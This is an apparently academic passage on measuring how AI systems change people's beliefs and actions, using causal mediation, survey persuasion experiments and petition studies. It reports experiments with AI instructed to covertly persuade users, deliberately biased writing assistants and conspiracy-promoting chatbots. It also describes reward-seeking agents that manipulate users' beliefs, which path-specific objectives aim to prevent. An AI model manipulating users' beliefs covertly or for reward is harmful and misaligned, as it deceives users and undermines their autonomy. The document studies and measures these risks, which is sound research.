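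The constant ratio could still mislead if all three also made people think about their savings, in proportion to how much they raised doubt. A credible guarantee for the bank would separate the two effects, because it makes people think about their savings while lowering their doubt. If withdrawals then fall, thinking about savings cannot be the main cause of withdrawals.

*Perturbation graphs, invariant causal prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021) describes a more systematic version, in which researchers intervene on several variables and record everything each intervention changes. If trust in the assistant affects belief, and belief affects withdrawals, then changing trust should change both belief and withdrawals, changing belief should change withdrawals but not trust, and changing withdrawals should change neither of the others. If an intervention on belief also changes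 trust, either the intervention is fat-handed or belief affects trust. The method then applies transitive reduction, which drops a direct link between two variables when a longer route already connects them. An investigator who wants to know how much trust affects withdrawals *without* going through belief can't rely on that rule alone, because it would drop the direct link from trust to withdrawals without testing whether it exists.

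All these remedies depend on measuring the side effects, which psychologists seldom do well. *Making inferential leaps* (2022), a paper on manipulation checks, reports Chester and Lasko's finding that researchers validate most manipulations either not at all or only with convergent measures. Convergent measures can show that the intended variable changed, but not that fear, trust and attention stayed the same.

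### Errors in the measure of belief

A researcher who measures belief badly will get a wrong split even from a clean intervention. The *reliability* of a measure is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people rather than noise, such as misread questions and careless clicks.

Suppose the AI raises withdrawals by 0.30 on some scale. It raises belief by 0.5, and each unit of belief raises withdrawals by 0.4, so 0.20 of the effect runs through belief and the other 0.10 is direct. The belief measure has a reliability of 0.6 within each group. Noise averages out when the researcher compares the groups, so she still finds that the AI raises belief by 0.5. But noise also weakens the link between a person's answers and her behaviour, so a simple linear analysis will estimate that link as 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The estimated effect through belief is then 0.5 × 0.24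 = 0.12, and the estimated direct effect is 0.18. Belief appears to account for 40% of the total effect instead of two thirds, and a larger sample would not correct this error.

If the researcher knows the reliability, she can divide 0.12 by 0.6 and recover the 0.20. If she wrongly assumes it is 0.8, she gets 0.15. The hidden anxiety discussed earlier raises the estimate, so a study with both faults may be roughly right by accident.

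Measurements of belief can also be biased, because participants who guess what the study is about may overstate their doubts after talking to the AI. If they overstate them by 0.25 and there is no random noise, the researcher records a rise of 0.75 in belief instead of 0.5. She then reports an effect of 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 through belief and no direct effect.

A measure can also be reliable without measuring a single thing. Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, holds that a measure is valid only if the attribute it is supposed to measure causes the answers. His example is "impaired concentration", which patients use to describe going blank, having intrusive thoughts and drifting off topic. These have different causes and effects, so one score for all three doesn't measure any single state. "The bank is unsound" has the same weakness. Two depositors may both agree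 with it every time they are asked, which makes the question reliable, but one may mean that the bank's loans are bad and the other that it will run out of cash this week, and only the second has a reason to hurry to withdraw money.

*Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* uses total cholesterol as a medical parallel. The total combines HDL, which protects against heart disease, with LDL, which does the opposite. Two people with the same total can have different risks, so the question of what happens if a doctor raises someone's total cholesterol has no single answer, even without confounding or random error. Asking separately about the bank's assets, its cash and other depositors would be like measuring HDL and LDL separately. Eronen doubts that statistics alone can find the right divisions, because different causal structures can explain the same pattern of answers equally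 well. He still thinks psychological measurement can be useful, and researchers have better reason to trust a result they find with several differently worded questions.

### When belief is part of the event

The difficulty so far has been practical, but it becomes logical when the event consists partly of what people believe. On Searle's account of money, for instance, no experiment can remove a banknote's status as money while people still accept it as money. The natural direct effect would require a world in which the AI is present, everyone still accepts the notes, and the notes are no longer money. Ordinary cross-world quantities can't be observed, but they don't require a contradiction like this one.

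Some necessary connections don't create this problem. Changing a depositor's belief presumably also changes her brain, so one could object that every intervention on belief is fat-handed and that only her brain state causes her withdrawal. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that such objections rest on mistaken assumptions about how to handle these connections. A researcher need not hold the depositor's brain fixed while changing her belief, just as she need not hold a car's wheels fixed while testing whether driving it wears out the road. Unlike her belief and her brain state, the depositor's belief and her withdrawal are distinct, since either could occur without the other.

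*Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* examines whether experiments can show that some things make up another. Its premise is that researchers can change a whole and its parts only through common causes, so any informative intervention must be fat-handed, meaning that it changes both at once. The resulting data fit two explanations, that the parts make up the whole or that one cause affects two separate things. The paper proposes requiring the intervention to be precise at each level on which it operates. For a currency, the intervention could change both the notes' status and people's acceptance of them, but not their trust in the government. This could help to show that acceptance makes up the status, but it would not reveal a direct effect, because none exists.

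Many events consist partly of beliefs, and the way such an event is defined can determine how an AI's effect on it is split between changed beliefs and direct action. Suppose an official report defines a bank run as at least half of depositors losing confidence *and* at least a quarter of deposits leaving. Changed beliefs alone would destroy most people's confidence but move only a fifth of deposits, since many doubters never get round to withdrawing their money. AI agents alone would move a third of deposits without anyone losing confidence. Neither would cause a run as defined, but together they would, so the whole effect is an interaction. An investigator can avoid most of this problem by reporting the two parts of the definition separately. She can divide the withdrawals into those caused by changed beliefs and those caused directly, and count the loss of confidence as an influence on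 beliefs.

### Building the separation into an AI's objective

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, researchers at Oxford and DeepMind, tried to use the same split in training. They start from the fact that an AI trained to maximise a reward will use any route that increases it, including changing what its users want or believe. Designers could try to reward only good changes, but they would have to specify which political beliefs are good. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose, and mention political beliefs as a possible example.

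The proposed remedy is to give the AI no credit for rewards that it gains through the delicate part. For each possible action a, the designers choose a default action ā and calculate

U(a, B(ā))

where U is the reward and B(ā) is what users would have believed after the default action. This has the same form as Y(1, B(0)), the quantity behind the natural direct effect. A banking assistant that earns its reward from transfers would gain nothing in this calculation by frightening customers, because the calculation gives them the beliefs they would have had if it had not frightened them. Nobody has to hold a real person's belief fixed, since the substitution happens in a model.

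One of the paper's examples is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path, because its calculation always leaves the person on the short one. But if the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short path. The objective stops the agent from using the person's position as a means, but not from benefiting when the position changes for other reasons.

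A second test used a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues treated their preferences as delicate and tried three ways of estimating how those would have developed by default:

- simulate a baseline recommender that picks articles at random,
- apply a simple rule for how preferences usually drift,
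- freeze preferences at their starting values.

All three reduced the drift compared with ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time, but preferences still moved. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics more often.

The method requires a causal model of the users and a way to observe their beliefs, and designers must decide which of those beliefs are delicate. It removes the incentive to change a belief only if the designers have listed that belief. If they list beliefs about the bank but forget trust in the assistant, the assistant can still gain by influencing that trust. When effects build up over several steps, experiments cannot identify the quantity to be maximised, because an early action changes something that later affects both belief and reward.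 Trust caused much the same problem for the split earlier. Designers can calculate the quantity in a simulation, but the accuracy of the result depends on how closely the simulated people resemble real users.

The method also makes an AI safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that unintended influences are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because most people can think critically and influences pull them in many directions. This hypothesis looks weaker for someone who gets most of her political information from one assistant. They also note that beliefs might not be stable if the articles a user finds most interesting would also radicalise him. A recommender would then radicalise him by showing him what he likes, even if it had no incentive to change his beliefs.

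## Measure how far an AI changes beliefs

The bank calculations all began with the 30% of depositors who came to doubt their bank because of the assistant. Researchers get real figures for changed beliefs mainly from survey experiments, in which paid volunteers report a belief or attitude, talk to a chatbot and then report it again. Most of these experiments are about politics, and many measure attitudes rather than beliefs in the strict sense.

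### The standard experiment

One of the largest studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities published in *Science* in 2025. Nearly 77,000 people took part in its three experiments. Participants passed a short writing test, gave some personal details and were each randomly assigned one political issue. They rated their agreement with a position on that issue by answering three questions on scales from 0 to 100, and explained their views in their own words.

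The researchers then randomly assigned the participant to have a conversation with an AI or read a single AI-written message. They also randomized which model she got, whether it had information about her, and which of eight rhetorical strategies it used. Immediately afterwards, she answered the same three questions again, and the researchers told her what the study was about. They used 19 models and 707 political positions, so the results don't depend on the quirks of one chatbot or issue. Personal data about participants made the models only slightly more persuasive, according to *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive*, a press account of the study.

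The *persuasion effect* is the average change in belief among people who received the message, minus the average change in a control group. If agreement rises from 40 to 52 in the AI group and from 40 to 43 in the control group, the effect is 12 minus 3, or 9 points.

With randomly assigned groups, researchers could compare only the final answers, but they also ask beforehand to make the estimate more precise. If people's answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8, the earlier answers explain 64% of the variation in the later ones (0.8²), so the study needs only 36% as many participants for the same precision. But a participant who has just answered 40 may stay close to 40 to seem consistent, or may report a change because they guess that the researchers hope to see one.

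### What the control group removes

Well-chosen control groups can show which part of an encounter with an AI changed people's minds. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 American adults who believed conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump or the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. One group discussed their theory with a chatbot, another read a fact sheet with 15 cited pieces of information, and a third chatted with an AI about whether cats or dogs make better companions.

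The chat about pets is a placebo, and the fact sheet shows how much the facts can change beliefs without a conversation. A health ministry that already publishes fact sheets would want to know how much more the chatbot changes beliefs than the fact sheets do.

Studies differ on how much a conversation adds to a written message. In the *Science* study, it added about three points. But Argyle (2025), who had GPT-4 argue about immigration and schools, found that conversation did little better than one generic message. The models and issues differed, and a three-point advantage is easy to miss. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment that questions people only afterward needs about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

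Researchers can also randomise which side the AI argues. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and instructed an AI to argue either for or against it. Average belief rose when the AI argued for the theory and fell when it argued against it. Regression to the mean cannot explain this, since it would have affected both groups in the same way. The gap between the two groups combines both effects, so without a neutral group it can be mistaken for the effect of one AI. If one AI raises average belief by 6 points and the other lowers it by 6, the gap is 12 points.

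How far an AI changes beliefs also depends on the model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

### Shifting and switching

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a *belief switch*, in which someone changes sides, from a *belief shift*, in which their conviction moves towards or away from the AI's position. The study's 304 participants judged factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0% to 100%, read an AI's response and set the slider again. A move from 90% to 55% is a shift of 35 points without a switch, while a move from 52% to 48% is a switch with a shift of only 4 points.

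Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone produced the largest overall changes. Highly confident responses also shifted people's convictions but made fewer of them change sides, so counting only switches would have underestimated their influence. Many participants moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood which side it was on, and a simple average would count that confusion as resistance.

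Whether switches or shifts matter more depends on the event. In a referendum with two options, a voter's side matters more than her conviction, provided she votes. But a depositor might withdraw her savings as soon as she thinks there is a 20% chance that her bank will fail. If an assistant raises her estimate from 10% to 25%, it changes what she does, even though she still thinks the bank will probably survive.

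Wu and colleagues wanted participants to take a stance, so they did not let them leave the slider at 50%. A person with no opinion has to choose something like 49% or 51%, and may land on the other side the second time for no particular reason. Every trial also included an AI response, so the experiment compares kinds of response but cannot show how many people would have switched sides without seeing one.

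*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) shows how large that number can be. Its participants reflected on a policy with an AI's help before discussing it with other people. 30.1% of them changed their rating on a seven-point scale, and 13.8% moved between the categories for, neutral and against. In the control group, 17.4% changed their rating and 6.4% changed category. The AI therefore accounts for 12.7 percentage points of the rating changes and 7.4 points of the category changes, and nearly half of the category changes would probably have happened anyway.

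Over the whole experiment, including the discussion, the average change in opinion was no different with the AI than without it. An AI can evidently make more people reconsider without moving a group in either direction. A society's average belief could therefore stay the same even if an AI had a good deal of influence on individuals.

The ends of the scale cause another problem, because a person who starts at 95 on a 100-point scale can rise by at most five points. This may help explain why two studies conflict. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on housing, immigration and economic policy. It made them less confident in their views but never more confident. Yet in an election study described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, a chatbot that agreed with voters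 strengthened their preferences. The studies also measured different things, confidence in the first and preference between candidates in the second.

### The persuasion rate

A four-point rise in support means more if few people saw the message, or if most of those who saw it already agreed. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan devised the *persuasion rate* to take both into account. It estimates what share of the people who met a message and did not already agree with it changed their minds because of it:

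f = (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treated and control groups who support the position, e_T and e_C are the shares of those groups who were actually exposed to the message, and y_0 is the share who would support the position if nobody had been exposed. If nobody in the control group was exposed, y_0 equals y_C.

Suppose support is 44% in the treated group and 40% in the control group, and 80% of the treated group and none of the control group received the message. The persuasion rate is (0.04 / 0.80) × (1 / 0.60), or 8.3%. In a treated group of 1,000 people, 800 received the message, and 480 of those would not have supported the position without it. The message persuaded 40 of those 480.

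The result can depend heavily on how researchers measure exposure. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they counted the audience. The formula also measures only the net change. If a message wins over 60 people and drives away 20, the rate is the same as if it had won over 40 and driven away nobody.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) likewise treats reaching people and persuading them as separate steps. The difference is large for campaigns that use AI to text voters. One US firm has sent over 3 million messages, and about 1.2% of them led to conversations (over 35,000), according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. If each conversation raised the chance of support from 40% to 45%, the persuasion rate among those who replied would again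 be 8.3%, but average support among everyone who got a text would rise by only 0.06 points. People who answer a political text may also be easier or harder to persuade than those who ignore it.

### Voters and expert persuaders

The election study appeared in *Nature* in 2025 and covered three countries. Before the 2024 US election, voters explained their preferences in writing and then talked for about six minutes with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for Trump or Kamala Harris. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris bot moved almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump bot moved more than two points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters shifted by up to 10 points, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

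David Rand, a senior author, told the news agency AFP that about one in 25 respondents in the US and one in ten in Canada and Poland changed how they said they would vote. These fractions measure something different from the average shifts in points, though the numbers are similar. An average shift of four points could come from everyone moving four points, in which case few people would change sides, or from a small minority moving much further.

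In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) cites an analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 that found AI about as persuasive as humans on average, though results varied widely by model, topic and format. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then tested newer models against much stronger human opponents in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They released their results in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey.

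Participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions and then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament among 1,154 such workers, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

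| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 points (implied) |
| AI without limits | about 13 points (implied) |

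The coaching used the AI that had beaten the debaters. The debaters could see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and what the AI would have written at any point. Even so, their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The limits on the AI made much more difference. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

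Hackenburg and his co-authors attribute the AI's usual lead to the amount of information it delivers. The limits cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across the groups the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, whether or not they were accurate. But the limits also changed more than the amount of information. Participants' ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much they had learned from it, fell by nearly 12 points, while their sense that it understood them fell by 6.8 and their enjoyment by 6.4. Information probably explains most of the difference, but some of it may come from the conversation being less pleasant.

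The 13-point figure is a better guide to the influence of an AI that tries to persuade people in text, because nobody slows chatbots down in everyday use. The gap between AI and human persuaders may be smaller outside the experiment, where people can paste in prepared answers. The researchers disabled pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations.

They also counted people who changed sides. Among those who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. Some of these opponents would have changed their answer anyway, so the persuasion rates are lower. If 8% of opponents in the control group had changed sides, the AI's persuasion rate would be (48 − 8) / (100 − 8), or 43%.

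Dropouts can distort such comparisons if one group loses more people than another. In two of the experiments, slightly more people dropped out after meeting a human persuader than after meeting the AI, so the researchers calculated *Lee bounds* to check whether this mattered. If 96% of the AI group and 94% of the human group finish, for example, the researchers remove the surplus from the AI group by excluding the people who ended up most in favour of the position. They then repeat the calculation, excluding those least in favour instead. The true difference, among people who would have finished in either group, should lie between the two results. Even at the lower bound, the AI was more persuasive than the humans.

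### How long the change lasts

An answer given a minute after a conversation may reflect a new belief, an argument that is still fresh, or a wish to please the researchers. Asking again later helps separate these. Both groups have to answer again, because news events and second thoughts will have changed the control group's views too.

In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. Rand put the figure at about half for Britain and one third for the US. In the study that found only weakening, the loss of confidence persisted for up to 21 days.

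Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer, surveying 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. These were about 69% of the people in the three attitude experiments. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's advantage had therefore shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. Unlike the main experiments, this survey had no preregistered plan, but similar shares of people returned from the AI and human groups.

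Most of the loss seems to happen early. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only 1% would be left after five months. About 14% of the AI's effect lasted at least that long, and even at the low end of the interval, about 3% would remain. The comparison is rough because it combines different models and issues. But Hackenburg and his co-authors point out that an effect that persists for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers.

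A lasting change in belief may still be easy to undo. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction reversed the rise in conspiracy belief their AI had caused. Outside an experiment, people may never see the correction, or may see the original claim again, so a follow-up survey shows only how long a change lasts under the conditions its participants happened to encounter.

How long an effect has to last depends on the event. A bank run can be over in days, and the effect of persuading voters on the eve of an election has to last only until the next day. For a decision people make repeatedly, such as whether to keep a child's vaccinations up to date, the 1.9 points after several months are more informative than the 12.9 at the start.

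### Influence without an argument

In all these experiments, the AI had instructions to persuade, but a chatbot can also influence people who only want information or help. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* covers a study in *PNAS Nexus* in which 1,912 people read historical summaries. The chatbots had answered neutral questions with accurate facts, but biases in the summaries still affected readers' political opinions.

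The comparison case is especially important here because every summary leaves something out. A historian who describes a strike also chooses which grievances and acts of violence to mention, so whatever the reader would have read instead may also be biased.

Help with writing can have a similar effect. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports on a *Science Advances* study in which about 2,500 people wrote about social issues with an AI's help. The researchers made the AI lean left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and voting rights for convicts. Participants' own views moved towards the AI's position, and they moved more than when participants saw similar suggestions as static text. Because the AI's lean varied by issue, a general drift in one political direction cannot explain the result. The researchers biased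 the AI deliberately, but a developer could introduce the same bias by accident, and users would have no obvious reason to notice.

Warning participants about the bias did not help, whether the warning came before or after the task. Similarly, in *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs, which still fell by 9.1 points. The interval for the difference this made runs from −6.1 to 2.5 points, so telling people may have moderately strengthened or weakened the AI's effect.

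*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Its experiments randomly assigned some people to receive a general warning before they talked to an AI that tried to change their views. One experiment added a group who also learned the AI's specific motives. Differences in wording and timing may explain why some warnings work and others don't. A warning might also affect only participants' answers and not their beliefs, since someone who has just heard that an AI will try to influence her may not want to admit that it succeeded.

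Knowing that they are talking to an AI can also make people easier to persuade. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which an AI argued with people about matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more easily persuaded than those who believed it was a person, apparently because they thought an AI's mind couldn't be changed. If that also holds for politics, the comparison with expert persuaders may understate the influence of chatbots that are identified as such, because its participants didn't know whether they were talking to an AI.

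### Eight weeks of ordinary use

A survey experiment can require participants to discuss a policy with a chatbot for several minutes, but in ordinary use, the user usually has to bring the policy up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested how much difference this makes by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject arose naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

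The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, those shifts would be 0.85 points and 9 points. The effect of the open conversation is close to those found in the survey experiments, so AI could evidently persuade these participants.

On a question with only two possible answers, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. If attitudes followed a normal distribution and everyone moved by 0.36 standard deviations, at most about 14% of people would cross any given dividing line. The open conversation, which produced the 21-point shift, therefore probably moved some people much further than others, although the two-answer question may also have measured something different from the attitude scale.

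With equal groups of about 1,050 people and no dropouts, chance alone could move the estimate for hidden persuasion by about 0.09 standard deviations in either direction. Adjusting for people's initial views, using the earlier correlation of 0.8, would reduce this to about 0.05. The true effect could be zero, or perhaps as high as 0.12, but an effect near 0.36 would be very hard to reconcile with the result.

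Kalla concludes that survey experiments likely overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force their users into openly persuasive conversations. Tadepalli had argued shortly before that the striking results of such studies do not carry over to the real world, where he found no evidence of AI persuasion. The lack of visible cases is a reason to doubt very large effects, but a one-point shift would be hard to see in an election result. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that AI's persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real-world influence.

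The hidden and open persuasion in Kalla's experiment differed in more than secrecy. The hidden arguments were spread over eight weeks and depended on what users asked, while the open conversation focused on one subject and came later, so its effect had less time to fade. The small average effect of the hidden arguments could therefore have two explanations. They may have little effect even on people who encounter them, or they may work well but reach few people. If the policy came up for only one participant in ten, an average of 0.034 would mean a shift of 0.34 among those who discussed it, almost as much as in the open conversation.

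The two readings make different predictions about subjects that people raise themselves. If hidden arguments are weak, an assistant with a covert bias against a bank would worry few depositors even if they asked about it every week. If limited exposure was what held the effect back, the same assistant could do serious damage once a rumour had led thousands of depositors to ask whether their savings were safe. Recording how often each participant discussed the policy would help distinguish the two readings, but people who bring up a policy often probably differ from those who never do. A cleaner test would randomly prompt some users to ask about the policy, without telling them that the chatbot favoured a side.

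## Measure whether changed beliefs lead to acts

A depositor who raises her estimate that the bank will fail from 10% to 40% may still leave her money there. To find out whether changed beliefs lead to acts, researchers have to measure both in the same experiment, and the act should require the participant to give up something, such as money or anonymity.

### Real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments of this kind with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. Each participant used a seven-point scale to rate their support for a real petition, on a topic such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition or asylum seekers' right to work. They also rated the organisation behind it.

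They then talked for about seven minutes to an AI that was instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. With a control group of about a fifth of the participants, it instead discussed a neutral subject such as recycling. Everyone then gave the ratings again and had the chance to sign. The researchers counted people as signing only if they opened a separate page, entered a name and email address and agreed to receive emails from the organisation.

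The figures below are differences from the control group.

| Act | First experiment (8,000 people) | Second experiment (9,950 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directing a charity payment to the organisation rather than elsewhere | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 points | – |
| Clicks in a dull task that earned money for the organisation | +2.3 out of 100 | – |

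The clicking result is the weakest, because it is no longer statistically significant when one petition, about child poverty, is excluded. The effect on signing was fairly consistent across petitions. An AI can evidently get people to act, at least when researchers pay them to have the conversation and the act takes little effort.

The experiments also compared different ways of persuading. The first combined five AI models with three kinds of persuasive conversation, making 15 conditions. For each condition, the researchers calculated the average effect on support for the petition and on signing it. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.05. It would have been close to 1 if the conditions that changed attitudes most had also produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.18 in the second experiment, which compared eight strategies, some of which supplied facts while others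 targeted people's feelings or their readiness to act.

Facts about the issue changed attitudes but did not produce more signatures than other approaches. In the first experiment, an AI instructed to supply facts raised support by 0.20 standard deviations and signing by 12 points, while an AI with randomly chosen persuasion instructions raised them by 0.07 standard deviations and 13 points. In the second, supplying facts was among the best strategies for raising support but the worst for producing signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points against about 20 for the others. People reported learning more in the conditions that changed attitudes more (r = 0.87 in the first experiment), but reported learning did not predict the effect on signing (r = −0.15).

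The strategies' effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, but every strategy raised signing by at least 16 points. At least one strategy therefore produced many signatures while barely changing support. A researcher who measured only attitudes would have concluded that it had almost no effect.

### Persuasion and mobilisation

An exploratory analysis suggests why the effects on support and on signing differed. Support for the petitions rose mainly among people who had not supported them before, while signing rose mainly among people who already had. Existing supporters had less room to move up the scale, but Hackenburg and his co-authors checked this and concluded that it did not explain the pattern.

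Political scientists call changing people's beliefs persuasion and getting people to act mobilisation. For example, *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008) describes a mobilisation experiment in which Gerber, Green and Larimer sent some Michigan households letters showing whether they and their neighbours had voted in earlier elections. Turnout in those households was about eight percentage points higher than in the control group, although the letters gave nobody a reason to prefer one candidate to another.

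A campaign can change an election result by converting opponents or by getting more of its supporters to vote. Converting an opponent who is certain to vote changes the margin by two votes, while getting a supporter to vote who would have stayed at home changes it by one. But a survey that asks which candidate people prefer would detect only the conversion.

Mobilisation may still work partly through belief. The supporters who signed may have come to believe that one signature makes a difference or that many others were signing. Anything those beliefs caused is part of the effect through belief, but a question about support for the petition doesn't measure them. *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome* (2025) treats belief, attitude and behaviour as separate targets. In its hypothetical model, a strategy's impact depends on which of the three it targets and which the researcher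 measures.

### How much a missing correlation proves

Both correlations are very imprecise because they are calculated from so few points. The 95% interval is about −0.47 to 0.55 for r = 0.05 across 15 points, and about −0.60 to 0.78 for r = 0.18 across eight strategies. If both experiments estimate the same underlying correlation, combining them gives 0.09, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.51. Together, the experiments make a strong correlation unlikely but do not exclude a moderate one.

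Noise also pulls a correlation towards zero. The first experiment had only about 430 people in each persuasive condition, so chance could move a condition's signing rate by nearly five points in either direction. In the second experiment, the best and worst strategies differed by only 7.5 points. If half the variation in the effects on signing is noise, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as about 0.35, even with a perfect measure of attitudes.

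Earlier research on persuasive messages suggests the opposite. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compared effects within 317 studies of 22 message variations. The relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour, and intentions predicted behaviour especially well. Hackenburg and his co-authors cite this article among evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always correspond, but its main conclusion is that message designers can use one to predict the other.

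Some of that similarity may arise because most variations in a message have little effect on any outcome. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 variations, such as telling a story or not, and found small average differences. If one version of a message is barely better than another at changing both attitudes and behaviour, the two results agree without showing that attitudes drive behaviour. The AI strategies differed much more in their effects on attitudes, so the petition experiments are a harder test of whether attitudes predict acts. For now, those experiments are a reason to distrust attitude measures when comparing persuasive AIs, though two experiments by one team are not enough to overturn the 317 studies.

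Even if the true correlation between conditions were zero, a person's beliefs could still affect whether they act. The following invented example shows how, with each figure given as a percentage of all participants.

| | Strategy based on facts | Strategy based on encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Come to support the petition | 20% | 5% |
| Sign because they came to support it | 8% | 2% |
| Sign for other reasons the AI gave them | 8% | 14% |
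| Total effect on signing | 16 points | 16 points |

Under both strategies, 40% of the people who changed their minds signed because of it. But the strategy that changed four times as many minds did not produce more signatures, because it did less to encourage people who already agreed. Changed beliefs account for half of the effect in the first column and an eighth in the second, a difference that can't be seen from the total number of signatures.

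*Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses* illustrates the general problem using a hypothetical dataset of 12 people who each read one of three stories. Being absorbed in a story and being persuaded by it have a correlation of 0.90 across individuals but −1.00 across the three stories' averages, so the story that is most absorbing on average is the least persuasive. Inferring what happens in individuals from group averages is called the *ecological fallacy*, and someone would commit it by reading the petition results as proof that belief doesn't affect signing. The reverse inference is called the *atomistic fallacy*, and an example is concluding that an AI which arouses more enthusiasm will collect more signatures because enthusiastic individuals sign more often.

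*Predictive Validity of an Empirical Approach for Selecting Promising Message Topics* (2016) reports a similar pattern in a real experiment. It compared messages about beliefs expected to matter for people's intentions with messages about beliefs expected to matter less. Contrary to the prediction, all the messages raised intentions. A mediation analysis suggested that the supposedly weaker messages also worked through the important beliefs, although they did not target them. The experiment did not randomise the beliefs themselves, so the usual doubts about mediation apply. It also measured intentions rather than acts.

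### A design that tests the link

If the people in one condition whose support rose most were also the most likely to sign, their changed beliefs may not be the cause. Agreeable people may raise their ratings and sign because they are agreeable, and randomly assigning the AI does not remove this confounding.

A better experiment would adapt the correction test from the bank example by giving the correction before anyone can act. After the AI had made its case, researchers would give a random half of the participants accurate facts supporting the other side and give the rest neutral text, then measure support and offer everyone the petition. If the opposing facts lowered the share of supporters by 10 points and the share of signers by 4 points, 40% of the people who withdrew their support would have decided not to sign as a result. As with any correction, that figure assumes that the facts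 affected signing only by changing support.

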